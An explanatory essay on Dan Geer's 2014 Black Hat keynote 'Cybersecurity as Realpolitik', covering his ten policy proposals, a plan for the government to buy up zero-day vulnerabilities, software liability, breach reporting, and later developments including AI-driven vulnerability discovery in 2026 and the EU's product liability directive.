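# Dan Geer's 2014 Black Hat keynote "Cybersecurity as Realpolitik": its proposals, its critics and what became law

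## The speech, its argument and its first reception

On 6 August 2014 the American computer security analyst Dan Geer gave the keynote address, "Cybersecurity as Realpolitik", at Black Hat USA, an annual conference in Las Vegas for computer security professionals. He read an essay aloud for about an hour to an audience of thousands. Most of it consisted of ten policy proposals, which included compulsory reporting of serious breaches, legal liability for software makers, and a standing offer by the US government to buy every software flaw on the market and publish it.

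Geer was then chief information security officer of In-Q-Tel, a not-for-profit investment firm that backs technology useful to the CIA and other US intelligence agencies. He spoke for himself and said he held no security clearance. Black Hat (2014) announced him as its speaker and listed his work at MIT in the 1980s on the Kerberos login protocol, a security consultancy he founded on Wall Street in 1992, five appearances before Congress and a Harvard doctorate in biostatistics. The doctorate may explain his taste for comparisons with public health. He was also the lead author of "CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly", a 2003 paper which argued that Microsoft's dominance of desktop operating systems threatened national security. His employer, the consultancy @stake, fired him the day the paper came out.

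The timing suited a speech about policy. A year earlier Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), had disclosed how widely the agency spied on Internet traffic, and thieves had since taken customer data from Target and eBay. Reuters reported from Las Vegas, in an article carried by Carrier Management (2014), that some security experts were outraged by the spying but more afraid of enemies who could sabotage utilities or wipe out stored data. A growing number of them wanted the government to act. Geer said that cybersecurity was at last "being taken seriously", but that this was not the same as being taken usefully or coherently.

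A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use to make it do what its owner does not want. The maker fixes it by issuing a patch, corrected code that users then have to install. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the maker does not yet know about, so no patch exists. Whoever finds one can tell the maker, keep it or sell it. *Disclosing vs. Hoarding Vulnerabilities*, by the security writer Bruce Schneier, described a rich market in zero-days for attack, with military and criminal buyers. The US government was one of the big customers. *Should the U.S. Government Change Its Approach to Zero-Day Exploits?*, a 2014 post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, relayed the allegation that the government made sellers sign non-disclosure agreements to keep the vulnerabilities unpatched for as long as possible.

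### The argument

The published text, Geer's *Cybersecurity as Realpolitik* (2014), is labelled "nominal delivery draft". He departed from it on stage, but the differences that listeners caught are small. In a transcript, he opens with a remark about needing his glasses that is not in the draft. The draft describes vulnerabilities as "scarce enough" for his purchase plan to work, while the reporter for CIO Australia (2014) heard "sparse enough".

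Geer began by arguing that all security technology is dual use, because a program that finds a hole for a defender can also find it for an attacker. He thought the tools currently favoured attack, and cited Chris Inglis, who had just retired as deputy director of the NSA. Inglis had said that if cybersecurity were scored like soccer, the tally would be 462-456 twenty minutes into the game. A score like that would mean that both sides were strong in attack and neither could stop the other from scoring.

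This is weak evidence, because it is one official's quip, which Geer confirmed with Inglis privately, and it is not based on any count. Inglis was well placed to judge, though, and Geer has not changed his mind since. In The Cipher Brief's *An Exclusive Chat with Cyber Legend Dan Geer*, an interview from Donald Trump's second term, he said that offence still had the structural advantage and that machine learning would soon provide a natural experiment to test this.

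Geer then argued that once a subject runs through nearly every part of life, the gap between the results of good and bad policy widens while good policy gets harder to find. As a warning, he offered four "verities of government": ideas that matter seldom appeal to people, ideas that appeal to people seldom matter, some problems can't be solved well, and any remedy has side effects. He had given nearly the same list in *Cybersecurity and National Policy* (Geer, 2010), where he also explained why government has to be involved, a point the speech mostly takes for granted. He argued there that the market would not solve the problem by itself, because he saw little demand for security among the public or inside government, and the US government bought too small a share of the world's software to push makers towards safer products.

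Then came the states. Geer borrowed four premises from the realist school of international relations:

- The international system is anarchic, with no authority above the states.
- States are its most important actors.
- Each state behaves as a single rational actor.
- Every state's first concern is to survive.

On these premises, a state that spends heavily on attack acts sensibly. Technology keeps expanding what attackers can do, and citizens keep depending on more things that attackers can reach. Geer concluded that a realist would call defence irrelevant and see two options left, going on the offensive or getting out of the line of fire altogether. He placed people who were reducing their reliance on digital services, including himself, in the second group and called them "entirely rational".

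Geer took the title's "realpolitik" from the British historian E. H. Carr, in the sense that what succeeds is right and what fails is wrong, that the way the world is has no moral dimension, and that nobody can govern successfully on principle. "I find that distasteful", he told the audience, adding that in his own life he gave up advantage for principle every day, though he conceded that this might be a failing. He thought security people filled their mailing lists and conferences with principles while facing opponents who cared about power, and he wanted policies that would still work against those opponents. In his abstract, he wrote that some people wish for safety and others for order, that neither group will get its wish, and that what remains is to look for "the least worst thing".

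In October 2014 the security researcher Michal Zalewski wrote on Dailydave, a mailing list for security specialists, that a principled stand gains very little in international affairs. Geer replied in the thread *I am the reason we cannot have nice things on the Internet* (2014) that this was exactly his point.

The ten proposals follow less closely from the premises than the title suggests. The purchase plan fits, since publishing every flaw would empty rival states' arsenals. So do the proposals on fallbacks and on running vital services without the Internet, which would reduce exposure to attack. But compulsory reporting and liability are ordinary domestic regulation, and one can favour both without holding any view on anarchy among states. The purchase plan is also hard to reconcile with the premise that a state acts as one, because one arm of the US government would publish flaws that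 another might want to keep for spying. Geer did not address that conflict. It seems fairer to read his realism as a limit on what to hope for than as the basis from which he derived his proposals.

### The ten proposals

Geer said that none of the proposals was fully formed and that their order meant nothing. He expected strong objections and thought he might change his mind. He seems to have already changed it about regulating software quality, which he wrote in 2010 would merely export the software business to China. In the draft, each proposal has a heading that includes a verdict.

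| No. | Subject | Verdict | What Geer proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mandatory reporting | YES/Tiered | The law makes firms report severe security failures; they report near misses voluntarily |
| 2 | Net neutrality | CHOICE | Internet providers either answer for the content they carry or stop inspecting it |
| 3 | Source code liability | CHOICE | Makers either hand over their source code and let users disable parts of it, or pay for the damage it causes |
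| 4 | Strike back | LIMITED YES | Only the largest players, working with governments, hit back at attackers |
| 5 | Fall backs and resiliency | TOO COMPLICATED FOR ONE POLICY | Embedded systems that nobody can update from a distance stop working by a fixed date |
| 6 | Vulnerability finding | HEGEMONY | The US government outbids every other buyer of vulnerabilities and publishes what it buys |
| 7 | Right to be forgotten | YES | Individuals can have information about themselves taken out of easy reach |
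| 8 | Internet voting | NO | Nobody votes over the Internet |
| 9 | Abandonment | CERTAINTY OF CONSEQUENCES | A maker that stops supporting a program releases its code to the public |
| 10 | Convergence | DEFAULT DENY | Operators of critical infrastructure prove that they can work without the Internet |

"Default deny" is a setting for a firewall, the filter that guards a network, that blocks everything the owner has not expressly allowed. Geer applied the idea to the habit of moving one service after another onto the Internet and giving up the older way of providing it.

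Four of the ten stand somewhat apart from the rest, and they have had quite different fates.

**Net neutrality** is the principle that an Internet provider should carry all traffic on equal terms. Geer proposed giving each provider a choice between two arrangements. It could charge by content and be responsible for any harm that content did, because "inspecting brings with it a responsibility for what you learn". Or it could receive the legal protection of a common carrier, such as a telephone company, if it never inspected the content. US rules have since changed several times without offering providers this choice. Regulators imposed common-carrier rules on all providers in 2015, repealed them in 2017 and restored them in 2024, and a federal appeals court struck them down in January 2025.

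**Striking back** means breaking into the machines of whoever attacked you. Geer endorsed it only to a very limited extent, because attackers share infrastructure with innocent people and are hard to identify. He cited the joint action by Microsoft and the FBI against the GameOver Zeus malware as the kind of operation that works, but said such operations were expensive and in short supply. He advised smaller organisations and individuals to concentrate on recovering quickly. In the US, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes unauthorised break-ins a crime even for victims. Bills in 2017 and 2019 would have given defenders some freedom to strike back, but Congress did not pass them.

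**The right to be forgotten** was new when Geer spoke in August 2014. Three months earlier, the European Union's highest court had ruled that people could ask search engines to drop certain links about them. Geer, who defined privacy as "the effective capacity to misrepresent yourself", thought the ruling was right but too weak, because cheap sensors were making everyone observable and identifiable at a distance. The EU has since included a right to erasure in its General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018. The United States has no general federal equivalent, but a 2023 California law lets residents send one deletion request to all registered data brokers and requires brokers to act on these requests from August 2026.

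Geer spent the least time on **internet voting**, which he opposed because motivated and expert opponents are almost impossible to defend against. The audience hardly needed persuading. *10 Ways to Make the Internet Safe from Cyber Attacks* (Tucker, 2014) reports that it burst out laughing at the words. Even so, more than half of the US states let some voters, chiefly soldiers and citizens abroad, return ballots electronically, though most Americans still cannot vote that way. In Estonia's 2023 parliamentary election, just over half of the votes were cast online.

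Nothing in this later history shows that the speech affected it. The American fight over net neutrality and the European ruling were both under way before Geer spoke.

### Reception in 2014

The speech quickly drew praise, mostly from people recommending that others read it. The Harvard law professor Jack Goldsmith recommended it the next day in *Dan Geer Cybersecurity Keynote at Black Hat*, on Lawfare, a blog about national security law. Boing Boing called it "a veritable manifesto for a better world", and Threatpost (2014), a security news site, reported a rapt audience and likened Geer's list of proposals to the Ten Commandments. These recommendations show that people admired the speech, but are little evidence of whether anyone would have voted for its proposals.

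Commentators were more pessimistic about whether the proposals would be adopted. Help Net Security's *CIA's venture firm CISO offers singular solutions for cyber problems* was the bluntest of the trade reports. It said that most of the proposals, if not all, would probably never come about, "and maybe they shouldn't", though they might start a useful discussion. People at the conference told Reuters that several were highly ambitious, given the stalemate in Washington and big business's opposition to new rules. Tucker thought only the net neutrality proposal had a real chance. Inglis, the source of the soccer score, was friendlier and said that some of the ideas, including liability, deserved broader discussion.

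Geer was pessimistic too. He told Reuters that he had seen no encouraging signs from the White House or Congress, and that the alternative was to wait for a major event, which he hoped would not be catastrophic. When an interviewer asked him about progress more than two years later, in the Internet Society's *Dan Geer Revisits 2014 BlackHat Recommendations* (2016), he could name no law, money or new organisation, only a broader recognition that something had to be done.

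Some of the coverage got the proposals wrong, usually by making them bolder than they were. Threatpost and Infosecurity Magazine's *Black Hat 2014 Keynote* (2014) both wrote that Geer wanted mandatory reporting of vulnerabilities. He had asked for mandatory reporting of security failures, a much narrower duty under which a firm would report a serious break-in but not every flaw it found. Tucker wrote that Geer would oblige software makers to build in fallbacks before release, but Geer had asked whether such a mandate was "a bad idea entirely". Government Technology told its public-administration readers that he favoured counterattacks "when necessary", but left out his advice that smaller organisations should concentrate on recovery. Lawfare's *Steptoe Cyberlaw Podcast, Episode #67*, which interviewed him later, was more accurate in saying that he favoured them "at least in some ways".

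Trade press reports emphasized different proposals. Peters (2014), in *Dan Geer Touts Liability Policies For Software Vulnerabilities*, put the duties of software makers first, SC Media's *Black Hat keynote talks cyber policies for field's future* concentrated on breach reporting and liability, and CIO Australia opened with the plan to buy up zero-days. Some programmers doubted the liability proposal. In October, a contributor to an open-source security mailing list hosted by Openwall (2014) warned that without broad agreement on what counts as unacceptable software, liability would only enrich lawyers. The contributor referred readers to Geer's speech in the same message.

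The purchase plan drew most of the attention among lawyers and on the security mailing lists. Opinio Juris singled it out from the ten proposals, declined to judge its technical merits and suggested that a disclosure policy might work better if countries coordinated it. In *Reflections on DefCon and Black Hat*, Paul Rosenzweig (2014), a former Department of Homeland Security official, called it Geer's most interesting idea but doubted that vulnerabilities were rare enough for the plan to work and that Russians and Chinese would sell. When Geer posted his text to Dailydave, Lim (2014), in *Black Hat keynote*, liked the idea of governments buying zero-days but asked why only the American government should do it. None of these writers disputed Geer's realist premises. The longest reply came in November, when Guido (2014), in *software security, disclosure, and bug bounties*, went through the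 plan almost line by line and rejected it as Geer had framed it, arguing that some programs have very few flaws and others have so many that buying one more changes nothing.

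## Should the US government buy every vulnerability and publish it?

Geer based his purchase plan on a change in how people find vulnerabilities. Until about 2006, he said, people hunted for them as a hobby and announced a good find at once, to claim credit before someone else did. Then software makers improved their products, hunting became a full-time job, and people who sold their finds stopped sharing them. Geer thought this had raised the share of attacks that used zero-days.

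Geer proposed that the US government openly corner the vulnerability market by promising to pay ten times any competing bid, then publish everything it bought. He expected the high prices to draw more people into hunting for vulnerabilities, so more would be found. Publication would then make each one nearly useless as a weapon, even if a rival state had already stockpiled it.

Some finders would refuse to sell to Americans. Geer answered that hunting for flaws relied more and more on automated tools, so somebody else would eventually find the same flaw and sell it, leaving the holdout with nothing. He called the need to sell before that happened "irresistible".

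Geer compared the plan to the attempt by the Hunt brothers of Texas to corner the world's silver, which is an odd model because their scheme collapsed in 1980. Unlike silver, the same vulnerability can be held by several people at once, so buying it doesn't take it away from the others until it is published and patched. The plan therefore depends on the government buying the same vulnerabilities that its rivals hold.

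### Earlier plans and the likely bill

Others had proposed something similar. Gaycken and Lindner (2012) argued that an international effort to find zero-days in bulk could deter sophisticated attackers by making their operations costly and uncertain. In March 2013 the Internet Governance Project, a group of Internet policy scholars, suggested a federal programme that would buy zero-days, let the makers patch them and then publish them. The group wanted the government to become nearly the only buyer, with strong laws to stop any agency, including the intelligence services, from keeping dangerous flaws secret. Geer's text has no such ban, and without one an agency could keep buying flaws in secret.

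Frei and Artes (2013), in *International Vulnerability Purchase Program*, estimated for the security testing firm NSS Labs what it would have cost to buy every vulnerability published in 2012 at $150,000 each. All 5,218 would have cost $783 million, and the 2,959 that belonged to the fifty vendors with the most vulnerabilities would have cost $444 million. The trade press sometimes misreported the second figure; Lemos (2013), in *NSS Labs Backs Global Bounty Program to Cut Software Flaw Prevalence*, gave it as the price for the top fifty products. Frei and Artes put the yearly losses from cybercrime at $10 billion or more, so a 10 percent cut in losses would cover the full $783 million.

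They also explained why criminals could not simply raise their offers. A thief can't pay more for a vulnerability than he expects to earn from it, while his victims typically lose far more than he gains. A buyer acting for the victims can therefore outbid him. This seems right about thieves, but it doesn't apply to states, which buy vulnerabilities for intelligence and don't need to make a profit.

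The cost has grown since. *The Case for a Bug Bounty Program of Last Resort* (Frei and Rochford, 2021) estimated that buying 81 percent of the medium-to-critical vulnerabilities of 2020, at $50,000 to $250,000 each, would cost about $1.7 billion.

Geer's own version is harder to price because he set no fixed sum. *Multiple overlapping zero day markets* (2015), quoting the scholar Mailyn Fidler, reports that the NSA spent $25.1 million on secret purchases in fiscal 2013, enough for an estimated 100 to 625 vulnerabilities. That is roughly $40,000 to $250,000 each. At ten times those prices, all 5,218 vulnerabilities of 2012 would have cost between $2 billion and $13 billion. The real figure would probably be lower, since nobody bids for flaws in obscure software. Geer also did not say how the government would tell a genuine competing bid from one a seller had arranged with a friend.

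### The condition: sparse or dense

Geer thought the plan's success depended on whether software vulnerabilities are sparse or dense, a question he took from Schneier. If a program has six vulnerabilities, fixing one removes a sixth of them (Geer rounded this to 15 percent), but if it has 6,000, fixing one removes less than 0.02 percent, too little to notice. He expected the plan to work if vulnerabilities were sparse "or even merely numerous". If they were dense, he thought taxpayers would keep paying for an endless supply of flaws and software makers would keep paying to repair them.

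Geer believed vulnerabilities were scarce enough for the US to corner the market, but he gave no count to support this. He called cornering the market "the cheapest win we will ever get". He also said that colleagues who analysed code were regularly seeing web applications of more than two gigabytes with 20,000 variables. He reasoned that only a machine could have written these applications, so a machine had written their vulnerabilities too. Geer said this might change his analysis, but he couldn't yet say in which direction.

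Schneier answered his own question differently. He thought vulnerabilities were plentiful but some were much easier to find than others, so two people often find the same one. Heartbleed, a flaw in the widely used encryption library OpenSSL, went unnoticed for about two years before two teams found it within days of each other.

If Schneier is right, the total number of vulnerabilities matters less than Geer's arithmetic suggests. The plan could hurt a rival even if a program had thousands, provided that the US bought the same easy-to-find ones the rival was relying on. The rival would then have to look for replacements that are harder to find. Guido's complaint that programs differ too much for one answer supports the same conclusion.

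### The objections

Rosenzweig's doubt that Russians and Chinese would sell does only limited damage to Geer's proposal, which needed someone in any country to find and sell the same flaws that Moscow had stockpiled, not Moscow itself to sell them. But buying from finders in China has since become harder. Rules in force there since 2021 forbid them to pass unpublished vulnerabilities to anyone abroad except the product's maker.

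The American intelligence agencies objected more basically that they wanted to use the vulnerabilities themselves. Geer had suggested his idea before the speech, and Schneier reported that by May 2014 the FBI and the agencies were calling such proposals unilateral disarmament. The NSA preferred to keep flaws that it thought "nobody but us" could find. Schneier replied that everyone runs the same software, so a flaw left unpatched in China is also unpatched in America, and that rich, heavily networked countries have more to lose. Even so, he wanted the government to fix almost all the vulnerabilities it found, "But not all, yet." Geer never estimated the value of the intelligence that the US would give up.

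Katie Moussouris and Michael Siegel replied to Geer in 2015 with *The Wolves of Vuln Street*, which presented a computer model of the zero-day market. Moussouris was then at HackerOne, which runs bug bounties (payments by software makers to outsiders who report flaws), and Siegel was at MIT. The model starts with a pool of undiscovered vulnerabilities. Attackers stockpile some of them, while defenders find and patch others. Each side gets better as it recruits and learns, and worse as people leave.

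In the model, the attackers' stockpile was very sensitive to how often both sides found the same flaw. With the model's settings, this overlap was 9 percent for young software and 0.8 percent for heavily tested software. Moussouris and Siegel concluded that better discovery tools drain the attackers' stockpile more efficiently than higher prices or more people. Because the overlap figures come from the model's assumptions rather than field measurements, they show only how the market could work.

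In *The Wolves of Vuln Street*, a HackerOne post about the model, Moussouris also made a simpler argument without the simulation. If a public buyer paid six-figure sums, she argued, developers and testers would leave their salaried jobs to hunt for flaws, and nobody would be left to fix them. Covert buyers can pay more without this effect because fewer people want to work in secret. Geer had counted a larger pool of hunters as a benefit but did not address where they would come from. Frei and Rochford, who favour mass purchases, acknowledge a related problem, which is that some developers write vulnerabilities so they can later report them for money.

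### How fast a stockpile goes stale

Both the pressure on holdouts and the hope of emptying stockpiles rest on rediscovery, which two teams measured in 2017.

The RAND report *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) used rare data on more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. (An exploit is a program that takes advantage of a vulnerability.) More than half were still unknown to the public. After a year, outsiders had found and disclosed about 5.7 percent of a given stockpile. CyberScoop reported shares of 0.87 percent after 90 days and 40 percent after 14 years.

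In *Taking Stock* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris searched public records of more than 2,600 vulnerabilities in Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL for flaws that two different parties had reported. The overall rate was 12.7 percent, with 10.8 percent for Chrome, 14 percent for Firefox and 21.9 percent for Android. These figures correct a first version that relied on duplicate labels in Chrome's database, which also covered repeat reports from one person or from Google's own testing software. That version also included the widely noticed suggestion that rediscovery of vulnerabilities the US government kept secret might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year. The revision dropped a thought experiment about the intelligence agencies' vulnerabilities, and it is safer not to rely on the one-third figure.

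If a fixed share *r* of a stockpile goes stale each year, (1 − *r*)^*t* of it is left after *t* years. This gives the following:

| Data | Yearly rate | Stale after 5 years | Half stale after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret exploits, 2002–2016 | 5.7% | 25% | 11.8 years |
| Four public bug databases | 12.7% | 49% | 5.1 years |
| Android alone | 21.9% | 71% | 2.8 years |

The calculation is rough. The public records don't measure a steady yearly rate. In Chrome and Android, more than 60 percent of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report, so a flaw that hasn't been rediscovered by then is probably less likely to be found again than the table implies. On the other hand, Ablon and Bogart used a survival model to estimate that an exploit lasts 6.9 years on average. At a constant rate, half the exploits in a stockpile would last no more than about 4.8 years, much less time than their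 5.7 percent figure suggests.

Neither study measured quite what Geer needed. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* pointed out that RAND's sample was small and possibly unusual, and that it recorded vulnerabilities becoming public, whereas the main worry is that another spy agency will find them and keep quiet. The public databases cover flaws found by people who report them, and those people may look for easier flaws than a spy agency does.

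Still, all these rates are too low to make a holdout's need to sell "irresistible", as Geer claimed. A holdout in 2014 could expect to keep a good vulnerability for years, and a state could replace the ones it lost. We can't tell from the studies how far tenfold prices would have raised the rates.

### Is the supply endless?

Older evidence on whether vulnerabilities run out was mixed. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, could not rule out that people keep finding vulnerabilities in a program at a constant rate, as they would if the supply were dense. Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, found signs of depletion in the operating system OpenBSD, though later work with more data showed that the depletion started later and was slower than he first thought.

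Two later papers tried to settle the matter by proof. In *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, Spring (2023) argued that no general method can list every vulnerable state of every program. Such a method would also solve the halting problem, which asks whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, and Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can do that. Real computers have finite memory, but a program with 3.5 gigabytes to use has more than 10 to the power of eight billion possible states, far too many to check. Spring concluded that undiscovered vulnerabilities are "essentially unlimited in practice" and recommended fast patching and resilient systems.

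The argument doesn't fully support the conclusion. Spring shows that we can't in general prove we have found the last vulnerability, but not that many remain. A program might have two left, or none, and we would be equally unable to prove it. One repair can also remove a huge number of bad states.

In *Vulnerability Abundance*, Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos (2026) present a 622-line program that starts with eleven vulnerabilities and writes a new module with five more each time it runs. After *k* runs there are 11 + 5*k*, so the total grows without limit. They say this resolves the debate over whether vulnerabilities are sparse or dense. It does prove that the set of all possible vulnerabilities is infinite, but Geer was asking about browsers and operating systems, not about a program designed to produce flaws. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos also write that their proof doesn't make any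 individual program's vulnerabilities infinite, and that someone might patch every flaw in a well-engineered one.

At the end of 2025, the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited had 1,484 entries, out of more than 200,000 in the public CVE list. A buyer who could predict which vulnerabilities attackers would use could ignore nearly all the others.

### What AI found in 2026

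In early 2026 Anthropic ran its model Claude Opus 4.6 on Firefox, which experts had been checking for decades. Aggarwal and Singh report in *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery* that the model covered about 6,000 files and filed 112 reports in two weeks. Mozilla, Firefox's maker, confirmed 22 as vulnerabilities for the CVE list, including 14 of high severity. In April Anthropic announced a stronger model, Mythos Preview, and gave it only to selected partners through Project Glasswing.

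The counts then rose quickly. According to the engineering site Tech Trenches, Mozilla's notice for Firefox 150 grouped 271 vulnerabilities that a single model had found into 41 CVE entries. Palo Alto Networks found 75 problems in its own products in one month, compared with fewer than ten in a normal month. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects with Mythos and logged 23,019 issues.

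According to Anthropic's figures, cited in *AI now finds software vulnerabilities faster than they get patched*, only 75 of the 530 high-severity flaws the company had disclosed through Glasswing, or 14 percent, had been patched. A serious flaw took about two weeks to patch on average, and several volunteer maintainers asked the company to slow down.

Aggarwal and Singh, who work for HackerOne, conclude that vulnerabilities "were always dense". They rely on a method from wildlife biology that Geer had once applied to software. It requires two searches of equal effort, with the flaws found in the first removed before the second. If the first search finds *n*₁ flaws and the second *n*₂, the original number was about *n*₁² / (*n*₁ − *n*₂). Finds of 80 and then 60 imply 320 flaws, whereas 800 and then 720 imply 8,000. The method is reasonable, but the 800 and 720 are made up for the example.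 The Firefox results can't replace them, because the later search used a stronger model, which could find more flaws even if few remained. They do show that decades of checking had left hundreds of flaws behind, so the number was not close to six.

The verdict is HackerOne's, not Geer's. Aitel and Geer (2025), in *AI and Secure Code Generation*, repeated the arithmetic of six and 6,000 and put the question at "the top of the pyramid of unknowns". They added that the question might stop mattering if AI tools could eliminate whole classes of vulnerabilities. They did call bugs "abundant", but said the skill to turn one into a successful attack was rare, "at least for now".

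That exception lasted less than a year. Aggarwal and Singh report that Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts on a set of Firefox vulnerabilities, while Mythos produced 181 working exploits on the same set.

These results make the purchase plan look like a worse use of money, although its aim looks more achievable. Geer wanted to pay heavily for discovery, which has become cheap. In the 2025 final of a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, AI systems found 86 percent of the planted flaws and 18 real ones, at an average cost of $152 per task. Repairs are now scarce, and a government that bought and published every flaw would add to a backlog that maintainers already can't clear. Publication has also become riskier. Aitel and Geer warn that AI can work out from a patch what it repairs, which exposes everyone who hasn't installed it. Frei and Artes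 would have given makers a deadline, such as 60 days, before publication, but Geer set no interval. Today the money would probably do more good paying for repairs, and liability, another of Geer's proposals, would at least give makers a reason to pay for some of them.

### What Washington did instead

The US government never made the offer. It decides whether to disclose each flaw through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which several agencies weigh its value for spying against the danger of leaving it unfixed. The process was still classified in 2014. The White House published a charter in November 2017, but the charter allows agreements with outside sellers to restrict what the government discloses. The vulnerabilities the government buys, which Geer most wanted published, can therefore stay secret.

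The government adopted bug bounties, mostly for its own systems. Frei and Rochford mention the Defense Department's programmes, including Hack the Air Force, which received its first valid report in under a minute. Such programmes protect the department's networks but do little to reduce a foreign stockpile of flaws in commercial software.

The closest thing to Geer's mass search came from a company, Anthropic. Penligent's *Project Glasswing and Claude Mythos Show the New AI Security Bottleneck* relays Anthropic's statement that about 50 partners used Mythos to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Anthropic did this without cornering a market, and these accounts do not credit Geer.

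Two measurements would do much to settle the dispute. The first is to apply the wildlife method properly, by having the same strong model search the same frozen version of a program twice. A steep drop in new flaws the second time would suggest that the flaws the model can find are running out. The second is to measure how many of the vulnerabilities in a real stockpile such a search would find. The only public evidence of this kind of overlap comes from the NSA hacking tools that a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked. Herr and colleagues noted that someone else had already found one of the five serious vulnerabilities in the leak, but warned against reading much into so small a sample. The NSA could check its whole stockpile against AI searches. If the searches found most of it, the agency would lose little by publishing, because those vulnerabilities would soon be worthless anyway. If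 they found almost none, buying and publishing vulnerabilities would probably leave Russian and Chinese stockpiles largely intact too.

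## Should firms have to pay for bad software and report breaches?

Geer's third proposal was to make companies pay for the flaws in their commercial software, whereas his purchase plan would have charged taxpayers. Most companies owed customers very little when their software failed, because software licences usually cap the maker's liability at the price paid or exclude it. Geer joked that religion and software were the only products outside product liability. He was broadly right about programs sold on their own, but a car maker can't excuse a crash by blaming the car's software, and US law also shields gun and vaccine makers from many lawsuits.

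### The draft and the USB stick

Geer wrote his draft law with the Danish programmer Poul-Henning Kamp, who had published a version of it in 2011. The draft has three clauses, numbered from zero.

**Clause 0** leaves intentional harm to the criminal law. The rest of the draft covers only accidental harm, such as damage from sloppy coding, inadequate testing or cost cutting. Nearly every hack is intentional, so the draft would cover little if read literally. Geer presumably meant the software maker's intent, because his example involves malicious software.

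**Clause 1** limits a maker's liability to a refund if the maker supplies complete source code that the customer can build into a working program, and a licence that lets the customer disable any part of it. The maker must also list where each component came from. The customer gets no right to change how the program works, and the maker keeps its copyright. The refund limit holds even if the customer never looks at the code.

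**Clause 2** makes everyone else liable for whatever damage their software causes "when it is used normally". Geer left legislatures and courts to decide what counts as normal use and how much a maker should pay. He expected most commercial software to start out under this clause, and allowed a phase-in of at most five years for makers to improve their products or move to clause 1.

Geer's example was a salesperson who brings new product documentation on a USB stick. You plug it in and copy the files. Geer said this is normal use, and that the operating system is defective if doing it makes your computer join a botnet (a network of hijacked machines), send out your credit card number or copy your design documents to the vendor.

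Suppose the operating system cost $150 and the theft cost you $40,000 (both figures are invented). Under clause 2, the system's maker would owe you $40,000. Under clause 1, it would owe you $150, or nothing if the system was free, on the theory that you could have found and switched off the feature that let the stick run a program. The salesperson's employer might face prosecution if it planted the malware, but the maker of the operating system would still owe the same amount.

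### Objections to liability

Jennifer Granick, a civil liberties lawyer then at Stanford, gave the Black Hat keynote a year after Geer. She thought software liability was inevitable and necessary, but expected it to make programming more expensive and more conservative. She also expected lawmakers to handle it badly for a long time.

Geer expected software makers to say his law would end computing as we know it, and he replied, "Yes, please! That was exactly the idea." His reply doesn't show whether the benefit is worth the cost. A better reply is that customers already pay for bad software, which they can't inspect or repair. Liability would shift that cost to the makers, who can. Customers would still bear some of it through higher prices, and some products that people would happily have used at their own risk would never appear.

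Granick's worry about lawmaking is harder to answer, because the draft leaves the most difficult questions to lawmakers. Clause 2 has no test for whether the maker was careless, or even whether its program was worse than competing ones. That avoids the need to define a defect, which the contributor to the Openwall list thought would enrich lawyers. But if vulnerabilities are as dense as HackerOne believes, every maker ships some, and only those that attackers happen to choose will pay. In 2024 the legal scholar Jim Dempsey suggested a compromise in which makers would be liable for well-known, avoidable flaws, but those who followed good development practice would have some protection from liability for subtler ones.

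Clause 2 would be riskiest for small software makers, because one lawsuit could bankrupt a two-person firm, while a large company can insure itself or absorb a loss. A small firm could avoid that risk under clause 1, but only by showing its code to competitors.

Geer pointed out that volunteers who give their code away already meet clause 1, and they have nothing to refund because they charge nothing. He also wanted them to be clear about how much care they had taken and to keep their code and build tools available indefinitely, which is a lot to ask of someone working for free.

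I think the weakest part of the draft is its assumption that access to the code protects the user. Heartbleed came close to testing this. OpenSSL's users had all the source code and could have left out the faulty feature by changing one setting when they built the program. Hardly anyone had a reason to do so before the flaw became known. Large customers could pay experts to inspect the code, and AI tools have made inspection cheaper, but a refund and access to a few million lines of code would leave a household little better off than before.

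### Washington proposes, then retreats

The US government came closest to Geer's view in March 2023, when the Biden administration's National Cybersecurity Strategy proposed shifting liability onto software makers. The administration promised to work with Congress on a law that would stop makers with market power from disclaiming all liability by contract. In 2024 Jen Easterly, the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), also called for a liability regime.

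Both were milder than clause 2. A maker that met a standard of secure development would have had a safe harbour, meaning protection from some or all liability, even if its software did damage. Neither let makers limit their liability by opening the source, as Geer had proposed. The strategy did share his position that volunteers should not be liable when a company builds their code into a commercial product.

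Congress passed no such law, and the government then loosened the rules for its own software suppliers. In June 2025 President Trump cancelled a Biden plan to have CISA check software makers' evidence that they developed their products securely. In January 2026 the White House budget office stopped requiring all agencies to collect signed assurances from software makers and let each agency decide what to ask for.

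American customers therefore still depend mostly on their contracts. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Delta Air Lines put its losses at about $500 million, and CrowdStrike replied that the contract capped its liability in the single-digit millions. Delta sued, and in 2025 a Georgia judge let most of the case go ahead. Such a cap protects the maker much as clause 1 would, but without requiring it to show anyone the code.

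### Europe makes makers liable

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces a product liability law of 1985, counts software as a product. It applies to products first marketed on or after 9 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", which left products launched that day under neither the old law nor the new one, and the EU corrected it in May 2026. Member states have to write the directive into their own laws. In Germany, the new rules cover apps and AI systems from the same date, according to Nicolas (2026) in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, an article on an Apple news site.

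Much of the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive resembles Geer's clause 2. The injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a link between them, but not that the maker was careless. A maker can't exclude its liability by contract or reduce it because a hacker exploited the flaw, and it may be liable for failing to supply a security update. The directive applies two years after its adoption, within Geer's limit of five.

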